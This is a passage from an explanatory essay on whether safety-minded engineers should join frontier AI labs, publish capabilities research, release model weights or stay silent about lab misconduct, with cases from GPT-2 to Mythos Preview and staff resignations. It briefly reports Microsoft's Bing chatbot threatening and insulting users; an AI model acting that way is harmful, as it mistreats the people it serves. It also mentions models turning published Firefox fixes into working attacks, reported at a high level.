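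### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith accepts most of what critics say about the danger. He puts the chance that companies like Anthropic are building something that will destroy humanity's entire future at 10 per cent or more. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

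He doesn't believe that anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nor does he believe that its medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do so anyway, but that people can misuse this justification, for example when they just want to be part of the action. He would prefer governments and companies to stop everyone from building superintelligence until researchers understand much better how to do it safely.

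He joined anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. His job is to help write the principles that describe how Claude should behave, and he thinks his background suits him to it. One objection is that the main danger comes from AI models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would do little good. He gives this some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. He also wanted to see firsthand how a lab works, after years of writing about labs from outside.

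Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He expects it to share evidence of danger, support regulation and publish safety research, and he thinks this outweighs what it adds to the AI race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He points out that a fair comparison would include what Anthropic's staff would do otherwise. If many of them would do safety work elsewhere, Anthropic has contributed less than it seems.

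He would not necessarily refuse to work for a lab that did more harm than good. He writes that an employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, but that a particular job can do enough good to outweigh that. He also agrees that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

Little of this reasoning applies to the engineer. Carlsmith's job is to make judgements about how an AI model should behave, so a substitute with different values might do it very differently. An engineer who speeds up training code has much less opportunity to act on her values. She would have to rely on Carlsmith's view, which he holds with some doubt, that Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm.

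### Karnofsky's case for working inside a lab

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and defended the decision that July in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He said he was not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president. He also thought the marriage gave him less to lose by joining, since nobody would have seen him as independent anywhere else.

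Karnofsky told Wiblin that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a company that competes at the frontier. It can develop safety measures that are easy enough to adopt that rivals will copy them. If its reputation for safety helps it recruit, rivals may feel they have to improve too. And it can tell the public how the most powerful models behave, whatever its rivals do.

Karnofsky's model for the first of these is the campaign for cage-free eggs, which Open Philanthropy funded. Campaigners had more success asking companies for pledges than trying to ban factory farming, because the pledges were cheap and the companies disliked the bad publicity. AI safety measures might spread the same way if they are cheap, but the comparison doesn't extend to a measure that would make a lab lose its lead. Karnofsky himself thinks that low risk will require government policy.

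He also expected that if everyone who shares his worries avoided AI companies and capabilities work, progress would slow only slightly, because others who want to win the race would take the investment and a lot of the talent. He would welcome the delay, but thought the overall result would be worse.

His estimate that progress would slow only slightly is a guess, and the evidence on scarce talent gives some reason to doubt it. If only a few hundred people can lead large training runs, and many of them worry about the risks, losing them might slow the labs considerably. The loss would matter much less if the worried people mostly do jobs that others could easily fill.

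Karnofsky's case also extends to staff who improve Anthropic's models, if Anthropic can do this good only while it keeps up with its rivals. The leading researcher could count that help towards the 35.2 units, but only if she were confident that Anthropic is better than its rivals by enough to make up for the extra competition, and that it will still be better when caution requires large sacrifices.

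### The case against safety work at a lab

Some opponents tell engineers to refuse every job at a frontier lab, including the safety jobs that 80,000 Hours recommends. They argue that most safety work at labs solves problems that would hinder sales of the next model, rather than the harder problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. The lab can then cite its safety team as a reason to let it continue. On this view, a safety researcher may increase the risk by making the lab appear to have the problem under control.

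The opponents' best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed the technique partly to make models do what people want, and it helped turn them into popular chatbots. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of safety research still reduces the risk overall. In terms of the formula, the opponents argue that safety researchers leave out a large *k*, because their results let other people at the lab move faster.

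Todd agrees that safety work sometimes has this effect, but told The Cognitive Revolution that a world with no safety research also seemed frightening. He thinks people disagree mostly because they differ on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thinks safety research has almost no chance of working will see an indefinite pause in AI development as the only hope, and lab work as at best a distraction from it. But people who expect AI to come anyway, and think we will probably survive it, will want good people inside the labs to improve the odds.

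Opponents also doubt that a new employee could steer a lab or warn the public about it. The lab is likely to reserve its most sensitive information for senior staff. An employee who raises the alarm can probably do so only once, since the lab can then move them away from sensitive work. And there may never be a moment so plainly dangerous that outsiders would have to act. Todd is more hopeful that a few people could make a difference, because the first improvements are often the easiest. But he doubts that many could stand working for a company they think reckless. He says that most last only a couple of years, and that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety has left.

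Critics also think applicants should find out much more about what a lab has done. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a letter complaining to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about OpenAI's past conduct. 80,000 Hours responded to such criticism by saying that listing a job does not mean endorsing the employer. In 2024 it restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

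Someone who plans to join a lab to make it safer needs to know whether the lab will let them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Several senior members left the following spring, citing a lack of support. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had reportedly not received the computing power. An engineer who joined because of the promise would have greatly overestimated how much safety work she could do.

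Todd suggests looking at decisions in which safety would have required the company to give something up, and checking whether it kept its earlier commitments. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* gives similar advice and warns that the staff's opinions are a biased sample. Most employees will honestly tell an applicant that the company does good, but people who think otherwise are less likely to work there.

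### When to leave

A job that reduces the risk when the engineer accepts it may not do so two years later. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try for other roles, and it advises employees to act if their work shifts away from safety. It also recommends keeping savings and close friends outside the company, so that they can still leave. High salaries make people slower to leave, and shares in the company may bias their judgement.

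Working at a lab can change people's views about AI risk. One respondent in 80,000 Hours' survey would not have been surprised if someone had joined a lab to learn, made friends there and come to think the risks were overblown, without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Todd therefore recommends writing down in advance what would make you reconsider, and giving the list to a friend who is willing to hold you to it.

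When he joined, Carlsmith said he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing as much public writing as he wanted. If he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped he would simply admit it and leave. He thought it more likely that he would leave because he could do more good elsewhere.

Leaving a lab has a different effect from declining its offer. Like the experienced workers in the German study, an engineer who has spent two years at a lab is harder to replace than an applicant. If she works on capabilities and leaves the field, the lab loses more than if she had never joined. If she goes to a rival, her knowledge may speed up its work. A safety researcher who leaves also takes experience that the lab will struggle to replace, which gives her a reason to set a higher bar for leaving.

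Someone who joins a frontier lab may be able to use that experience elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab staff that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". One of its examples is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Another is a group of current OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments without resigning.

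Before accepting, the engineer could write down that she will leave if the lab moves her from security to pretraining, or if it releases a model that failed its own safety tests. Conditions this specific are much harder to reinterpret later than a promise to leave if the work becomes harmful.

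## Deciding whether to publish or release capabilities work

If the engineer takes the job, her team may find a cheaper way to train models and want to publish it. Publishing would bring the team credit, help the lab recruit and let other scientists check the work. It would also help every rival that reads the paper. The usual defence is that other labs will find the same thing anyway, so publishing does little harm. Companies make much the same argument for releasing a finished model when they expect a rival to release a similar one.

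Merton's list of multiple discoveries suggests that other labs would often find a capabilities result that one lab withheld. But even if they were certain to find it, publishing would give it to them sooner. The harm depends on how much sooner, and on what they and everyone else do in that time.

### What nine months are worth

Suppose a new method lets a lab make 10 per cent more progress each month, and rival labs would each take nine months to find it on their own. Publishing the method lets each rival do 9.9 months' worth of ordinary work in those nine months, so it ends up 0.9 months, or about 27 days, further on than it would have been. The rivals keep that gain afterwards, even though they would have had the method by then anyway.

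That is much less than nine months, but it still matters. If one of the five is going to build the first dangerous system, publishing brings it forward by three or four weeks. If the engineer's own lab is well ahead of them all, publishing shrinks its lead without bringing the system forward, so the lab has less time to stop and run tests before a rival overtakes it.

Safety researchers might use the method too. If it speeds them up by the same 10 per cent, they will get as much done before the dangerous system arrives as they would have without the paper. Legislators gain nothing from a better training method and still lose three or four weeks. For the paper to reduce the danger, it has to help safety researchers more than it helps capabilities teams.

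The nine-month figure is a guess, and a small chance of a much longer wait can matter more than the most likely one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the rivals would need six months and a 20 per cent chance that they would need five years. The average wait is then 16.8 months, and publishing puts each rival about 50 days ahead. A team that considered only the six-month case would estimate 18 days.

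Nine months might also be the time the first rival needs. If that rival kept the method secret, and the other four needed 12, 15, 18 and 21 months, publishing would give the five labs a total of 75 extra months of use instead of 45.

The team can't check its guess about how long rivals would have taken without the paper by timing them afterwards, because they will have read it. If rivals match the result in four months, the team may conclude that they would have done so just as quickly without the paper, when they would have needed nine months. A paper gives rivals both the method and evidence that it works. That evidence makes it easier for them to justify spending money on the method, and sometimes it is all they lacked.

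### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 because it was concerned about misuse, such as disinformation. It released only a small version with 124 million parameters in February, followed by larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had publicly released a model as large as the full version. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the academic team behind a similar model called Grover had also adopted staged releases. OpenAI's delay had therefore influenced some of the groups best able to undo it. This influence belongs in *k* in the earlier formula, because an immediate release would have removed the example these groups were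 following.

Later that month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before released a full-sized copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate that training it cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students had adapted Grover's code, so the Grover team had made GPT-2 easier to copy while withholding the largest versions of its own model.

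The students argued that releasing their copy was reasonable because many other people could have made one. They also argued that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting text generated by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI came to accept part of this argument, and in *GPT-2 1.5B release* it gave better detection as a reason for publishing the full model.

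The students' copy of GPT-2 was available after about six months, and the original after nine. OpenAI had arranged for four research groups to use the delay to study misuse, bias and detection. In one test, 72 per cent of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A few months was long enough for useful studies like this, but OpenAI could not have kept the model scarce for much longer, because others could copy it for $50,000.

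### What GPT-3 told its rivals

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and far more expensive to copy. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier (2022), estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and published its version, OPT-175B, after 23 months. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months.

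DeepMind knew about GPT-3 while it was building Gopher, so Gopher doesn't prove that DeepMind would have built such a model anyway. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) found that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers they needed, but had not yet realised how useful such large models were or how predictably models improved with size. Cottier guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies by six months. On that guess, DeepMind would have needed about 13 months without that knowledge.

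Cottier gives a range of 1 to 18 months for the speed-up, so it could be small. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier also estimated, from trends in computing and one researcher's opinion, that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier findings on scale, he thought nobody else would have made either discovery for about six months. These estimates are not entirely consistent, and all depend heavily on his judgement, but none supports the claim that publication made no difference.

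OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private and let people use the model only through its own servers. That did little to stop the best-funded rivals, who could train their own model once they knew it was worth the money. Excitement about GPT-3 surged after users posted examples of its output on Twitter, so rivals could see what was possible even though access was restricted. Poorer groups gained more from the technical details. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, probably saved about a month by copying GPT-3's published training settings.

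Such details also build on one another. The chip company NVIDIA published tools for training very large models, and several teams used them to build models similar to GPT-3. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". A lab that withholds its model but publishes the software behind it may therefore help others replicate the model sooner.

Labs can also delay publishing a finished result. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to powerful models. A senior member of OpenAI described the wait as nerve-racking, because another lab might have published first. No one did, and Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly.

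### Anthropic's first Claude

In summer 2022 Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot and decided not to release it. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei wanted more safety testing and feared setting off a race to build bigger systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Amodei suspected he had made the right choice but called it "not totally clear-cut". In a later interview reported by NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

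The world may not have gained even that. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that OpenAI had considered a March 2023 launch for a chat assistant, alongside its GPT-4 model. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

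If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was ready, the boom would probably have started about three months earlier. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March, and the boom would have started more than three months later. Holding Claude back may therefore have done little more than offset the effect of building it and failing to keep it secret.

This comparison relies on the memories of a few anonymous people and on a March plan that OpenAI had only considered. A colleague of Altman's was separately working on a chat interface that might have come out sooner. The two accounts also give different dates. Reuters places the training of the first Claude in early 2022. If so, releasing it immediately could have started the boom well before the summer.

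A later boom would not necessarily have been better. It would have given safety researchers more time, but governments might have paid no attention in the meantime. Perrigo points out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years.

### The dispute over RLHF

While at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Opponents of safety work at labs cite RLHF as their best example. Christiano defended the work in his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and the comments on it contain one of the most detailed public arguments about whether a piece of research would have happened anyway.

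Christiano thought researchers needed a basic way of making models do what people want before they could study how it fails. He also thought companies were increasingly certain to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as it became more profitable, and that simpler methods worked nearly as well. Avoiding RLHF might only have delayed progress, which would then have come faster once people discovered how capable the models were. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

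One commenter thought RLHF had a much larger effect. He said it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that led to roughly $10 billion in extra investment. He didn't think others were about to do the same because, he said, the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. He also recalled that people working on RLHF used to say the work was valuable because it might not happen without them.

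Christiano replied that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have been about as successful. The commenter later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023 and had apparently been trained without RLHF. If so, the substitute for RLHF resulted in a much worse product. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly.

The two men ended up closer than they had started. Christiano estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have caused a delay of 1 to 4 weeks, and the commenter estimated about 8 to 16 weeks. Releasing ChatGPT and inventing RLHF had different effects, but by then both men were estimating the size of a speedup rather than assuming there was none.

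A different commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work could not have done any good, and if it wasn't, the work did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm had to be weighed against the benefits. He was right that inevitable work can still be useful, but it can also do harm by happening sooner. A researcher who takes credit for giving safety teams a technique two years early also has to count any harm from product teams getting it early.

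### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Only selected organisations could use it, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws.

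OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview appeared. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 and found it comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company's network, and it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on isolated expert tasks. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, and linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

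OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in 16 days, so this substitute, unlike Gopher, was coming anyway. But Anthropic later moved ahead. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

The defenders Anthropic chose had a 16-day head start over OpenAI's paying customers. They may have had much longer before anyone could use such a model without a company watching. OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and cut off a customer, but nobody can do that to a user who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Some people have noted that GPT-5.5's launch brought no cyber catastrophe. That could mean that the danger was small or that OpenAI's safeguards worked. An open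 release would have been equally harmless only if the danger was small.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking ability, it found a gap of six to seven months in October 2026. AISI estimated the hacking gap at four to seven months in summer 2026, down from a range of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

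Open models may be further behind overall than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the six-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it in October or November 2026, but that lag is an average, so it doesn't establish that any particular model has done so.

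AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Epoch AI has already used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

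The closed labs partly determine how long the gap is. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, so a company that sells access to its best model may help others build an open version. The four-month gap therefore shows how long followers take when they can use the leaders' products, rather than how long they would take on their own.

### The case for openness

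The dispute over open weights became public in July 2026. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter led by Microsoft, argued against relying on a few closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later Amodei warned that people could use AI models for cyber or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He also said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. Both sides had commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

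The letter's arguments don't depend on anyone else's plans. When developers publish a model's weights, outside researchers can examine it, find flaws and build safeguards without the company's permission. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders never detect. They also concentrate power in a few companies, and customers lose access if one of those companies is hacked or a government intervenes, whereas a government can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. The month before, Anthropic's customers had lost access to its two best models for nineteen days.

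Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself during a breach, and that Cisco has released open models that search code for vulnerabilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

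These benefits are a good reason to release tools that help defenders more than attackers, and models that are no more dangerous than those already available, a baseline that companies also use in their own safety policies. The benefits count for less when a model would be the first open one able to do something dangerous. If the harm would happen anyway because someone else would release a similar model, many of the benefits would happen anyway too. If that model is only four months away, waiting for it delays most of the benefits by four months and gives hospitals that time to fix their systems.

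Developers who are unsure whether to release a model also have a reason to wait, as long as they could learn something by waiting, because they can still release the model later but can't recall it once it is out.

### Working through a decision

The engineer's team should begin by naming the labs that would find the method without the paper. "Someone will" is too vague, because a lab already hiring people to solve the problem is much more likely to find the method than one that has never looked at it. The team should also ask whether those labs would publish. If they kept the method secret, one rival's discovery would do little to help the other four.

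Next, the team can estimate how long each rival lab would take to reach the same result without hearing about the work. The team's own lab probably has earlier unpublished results, and checking how long rivals took to publish the same findings may help more than intuition. These figures will be too low if rumours reached the rivals, and they leave out results that no rival has matched yet. The team should therefore include some chance of a very long wait.

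The lab should also consider who would gain from having the method early. Several capabilities teams could use a cheaper training method at once, while safety researchers might gain little from it. A better way to detect when a model is lying could help safety researchers more than capabilities teams. If a safety result also makes models easier to sell, as RLHF did, the lab should estimate its safety benefits and commercial effects over the same period.

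Finally, the team has options between publishing everything now and publishing nothing. It could share the method privately with safety researchers or release a weaker model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It should be wary of announcing the result while hiding the method, since the news that GPT-3 worked was what DeepMind and Google had been missing. If the news alone would prompt rivals to look for the method, the team has to keep the result secret too.

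With a six-month delay, each of the five rivals would gain three months' use instead of nine, putting them about 9 days ahead rather than 27. The team could write down now when it plans to publish and what it hopes to finish before then. If a rival publishes first, the team can publish the next day and lose little except the credit.

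## Deciding whether to withhold criticism

Suppose the engineer took the job, and two years later she learns that the lab cut a safety test short to release a model on time. She complains to her manager, who ignores her. She could tell the public, but she thinks the lab would fire her and replace her with someone who wouldn't complain. She decides to keep quiet and try to do better with the next model.

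Funders and outside partners can reason in the same way. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. A funder in that position may fear that criticising the lab publicly would end the relationship and leave the seat to someone who cares less about safety. An organisation that tests models before release needs the lab's permission to see them, and the lab can respond to criticism by giving the work to a more lenient tester.

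Some critics with no position to lose still avoid attacking a relatively careful lab because they think its customers and staff would move to a more reckless one. That could happen if the criticism is about one company's conduct and its rivals behave worse. It is less likely if the criticism leads to a new law, because the law would normally bind the rivals too.

### What the engineer has to estimate

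The engineer needs four estimates: how likely she is to lose her position, how much harm she would prevent by keeping it, how much her replacement would prevent, and how much harm the public could prevent with what she tells them. Her achievements so far are the best guide to what she would achieve by staying.

Suppose an employee of an AI lab would prevent 10 units of harm over the next two years and her replacement would prevent 4. If criticising the lab publicly gives her a 50 per cent chance of dismissal, the expected loss is 0.5 × (10 − 4), or 3 units. She should speak if the public can use her information to prevent more harm than that. But if she assumes that the lab is certain to dismiss her and that her replacement would prevent nothing, she will estimate the loss at 10 units and probably stay silent.

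The claim that someone worse would replace her is more plausible here than it was when she applied for the job, because a lab that has just removed a critic has a reason to choose a quieter successor. But if she keeps her job by staying quiet, the public learns no more from her than it would from that successor, so any good she does by staying has to come from what she says and does in private.

Her record may not support an estimate of 10 units. If she has spent two years arguing for better tests and the lab has added one minor check, she needs a reason to expect more from the next two years. If she speaks, she may also lose influence without losing her job, because managers can stop inviting her to important meetings. She should count this as a partial loss when deciding whether to speak.

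Replaceability also applies to disclosures. If a colleague is about to reveal the same thing, the engineer only makes it public a little sooner. But if everyone who knows about the test expects somebody else to speak, nobody will. If she were dismissed for speaking, she could still do useful work for a regulator or another lab, which would make up for some of the good she could no longer do in her current job.

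### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

Criticism has more force when the listener believes the critic may leave. A manager who expects to lose a good engineer over a skipped test has a reason to run the test. If he knows she will never resign or speak publicly, he can listen to her objection and skip the test anyway without consequence.

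Leaving too readily can also reduce the pressure on an organization to improve. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries. The railway lost the people most likely to complain, and public money protected it from the lost revenue, so it had little reason to improve.

He also discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters. Their objections became predictable and easy to discount, and the administration's members could believe they had considered the other side. Hirschman noticed that people in an organisation doing public harm can find it harder to leave as the harm grows, because they feel more needed to prevent the worst. The engineer might therefore treat each new failure at the lab as another reason to stay, when it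 is also evidence that her staying has not helped.

Her threat to leave carries less weight if she is easy to replace. If she took the job because the lab could easily have hired someone else, she can't also assume that her managers will give way to keep her. She may still persuade them, but only by argument.

### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In October 2023, she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about costly signals, actions that show you mean what you say because they would hurt you if you didn't. In one passage, they linked the release of ChatGPT to "frantic corner-cutting" by other companies and praised Anthropic for holding back Claude.

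The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues he had reproached Toner for the paper. He thought the paper had damaged OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later said that Altman had misled other directors to try to remove her from the board.

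The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, for reasons that Toner said went well beyond the paper. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but the staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

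Toner's case shows how uncertain each estimate can be. The paper endangered her seat, but she lost it after a much larger fight, so the chance of losing a seat through criticism alone remains unclear. The seat also gave her less influence than it appeared to. She later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The directors who replaced her in November were not known for work on AI safety. Zico Kolter, a professor who studies the safety of AI systems, joined the board the following August. If he counts as an equivalent substitute, the board went about nine months without one.

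The public learned little from the paper, which gave an opinion about events that anyone could have followed in the news. It learned more after Toner left the board and could speak without risking her seat, when she described the board's dealings with Altman and testified to the Senate. Anyone who expects to lose a position by speaking should consider whether the criticism contains enough new information to justify the loss.

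### Agreements that bought silence

People who stay silent after leaving a company can't be doing so to keep their position there. Some former OpenAI employees had signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, and that those who signed could not mention the agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who voiced no complaints was content or had signed.

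That same month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

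Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of what the company had done. A commentary from CASMI, a centre for AI safety research at Northwestern University, called it baffling that the signatories had written about paperwork instead of dangers. That criticism is partly unfair, since they were asking for permission to describe the dangers, but readers still couldn't judge how serious the withheld information was.

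Legal protection has since improved unevenly. California passed an AI law with whistleblower protections in 2025, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people it covers. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her because she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees will take note anyway.

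In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If it does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, people may disclose that the clause exists. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, with a choice of recipients, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation.

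The policy also has rules for outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. Their income and success should not depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, and they may publish anything except confidential information. Both rules make reviewers less likely to soften their findings to keep their access. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, and its board can change the policy.

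### Resignations and public dissent since 2025

Critics have had more effect when someone in their audience had the power to act. In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees objected to the company's plan to move control away from its nonprofit parent. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could block the plan, to stop it. Fortune carried OpenAI's reply that the nonprofit would be strengthened. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Others also objected to the plan, so the former employees can't take all the credit.

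Staff who protested against military contracts in 2026 achieved less. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to refuse the terms Anthropic had refused. An early count by The Decoder found 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. They wrote that the Pentagon was playing the companies against one another and "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

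OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that in April hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work. Google reportedly signed an agreement that month. The staff knew where their colleagues stood, but their employers had made no promises to one another. Some Google staff who opposed Project Maven had resigned, but a signature alone puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't expect the signatory to leave.

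The most widely read resignation came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He was resigning over an argument that other people use to justify joining. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so felt they had to build the technology themselves.

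Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Leike's resignation post had reached about 6 million, and the post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about 1 million. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only a few months and had not worked on safety there, so he probably gave up little influence over its policies. paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because senior people at the labs agreed with it.

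One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. He wrote that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

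Hubinger and Marks said this while working at Anthropic, so insiders may overestimate the risk of speaking out. But they were supporting an opinion that Amodei, their chief executive, largely shared. He told CNN days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. An employee who reveals that the company skipped a test might be treated very differently.

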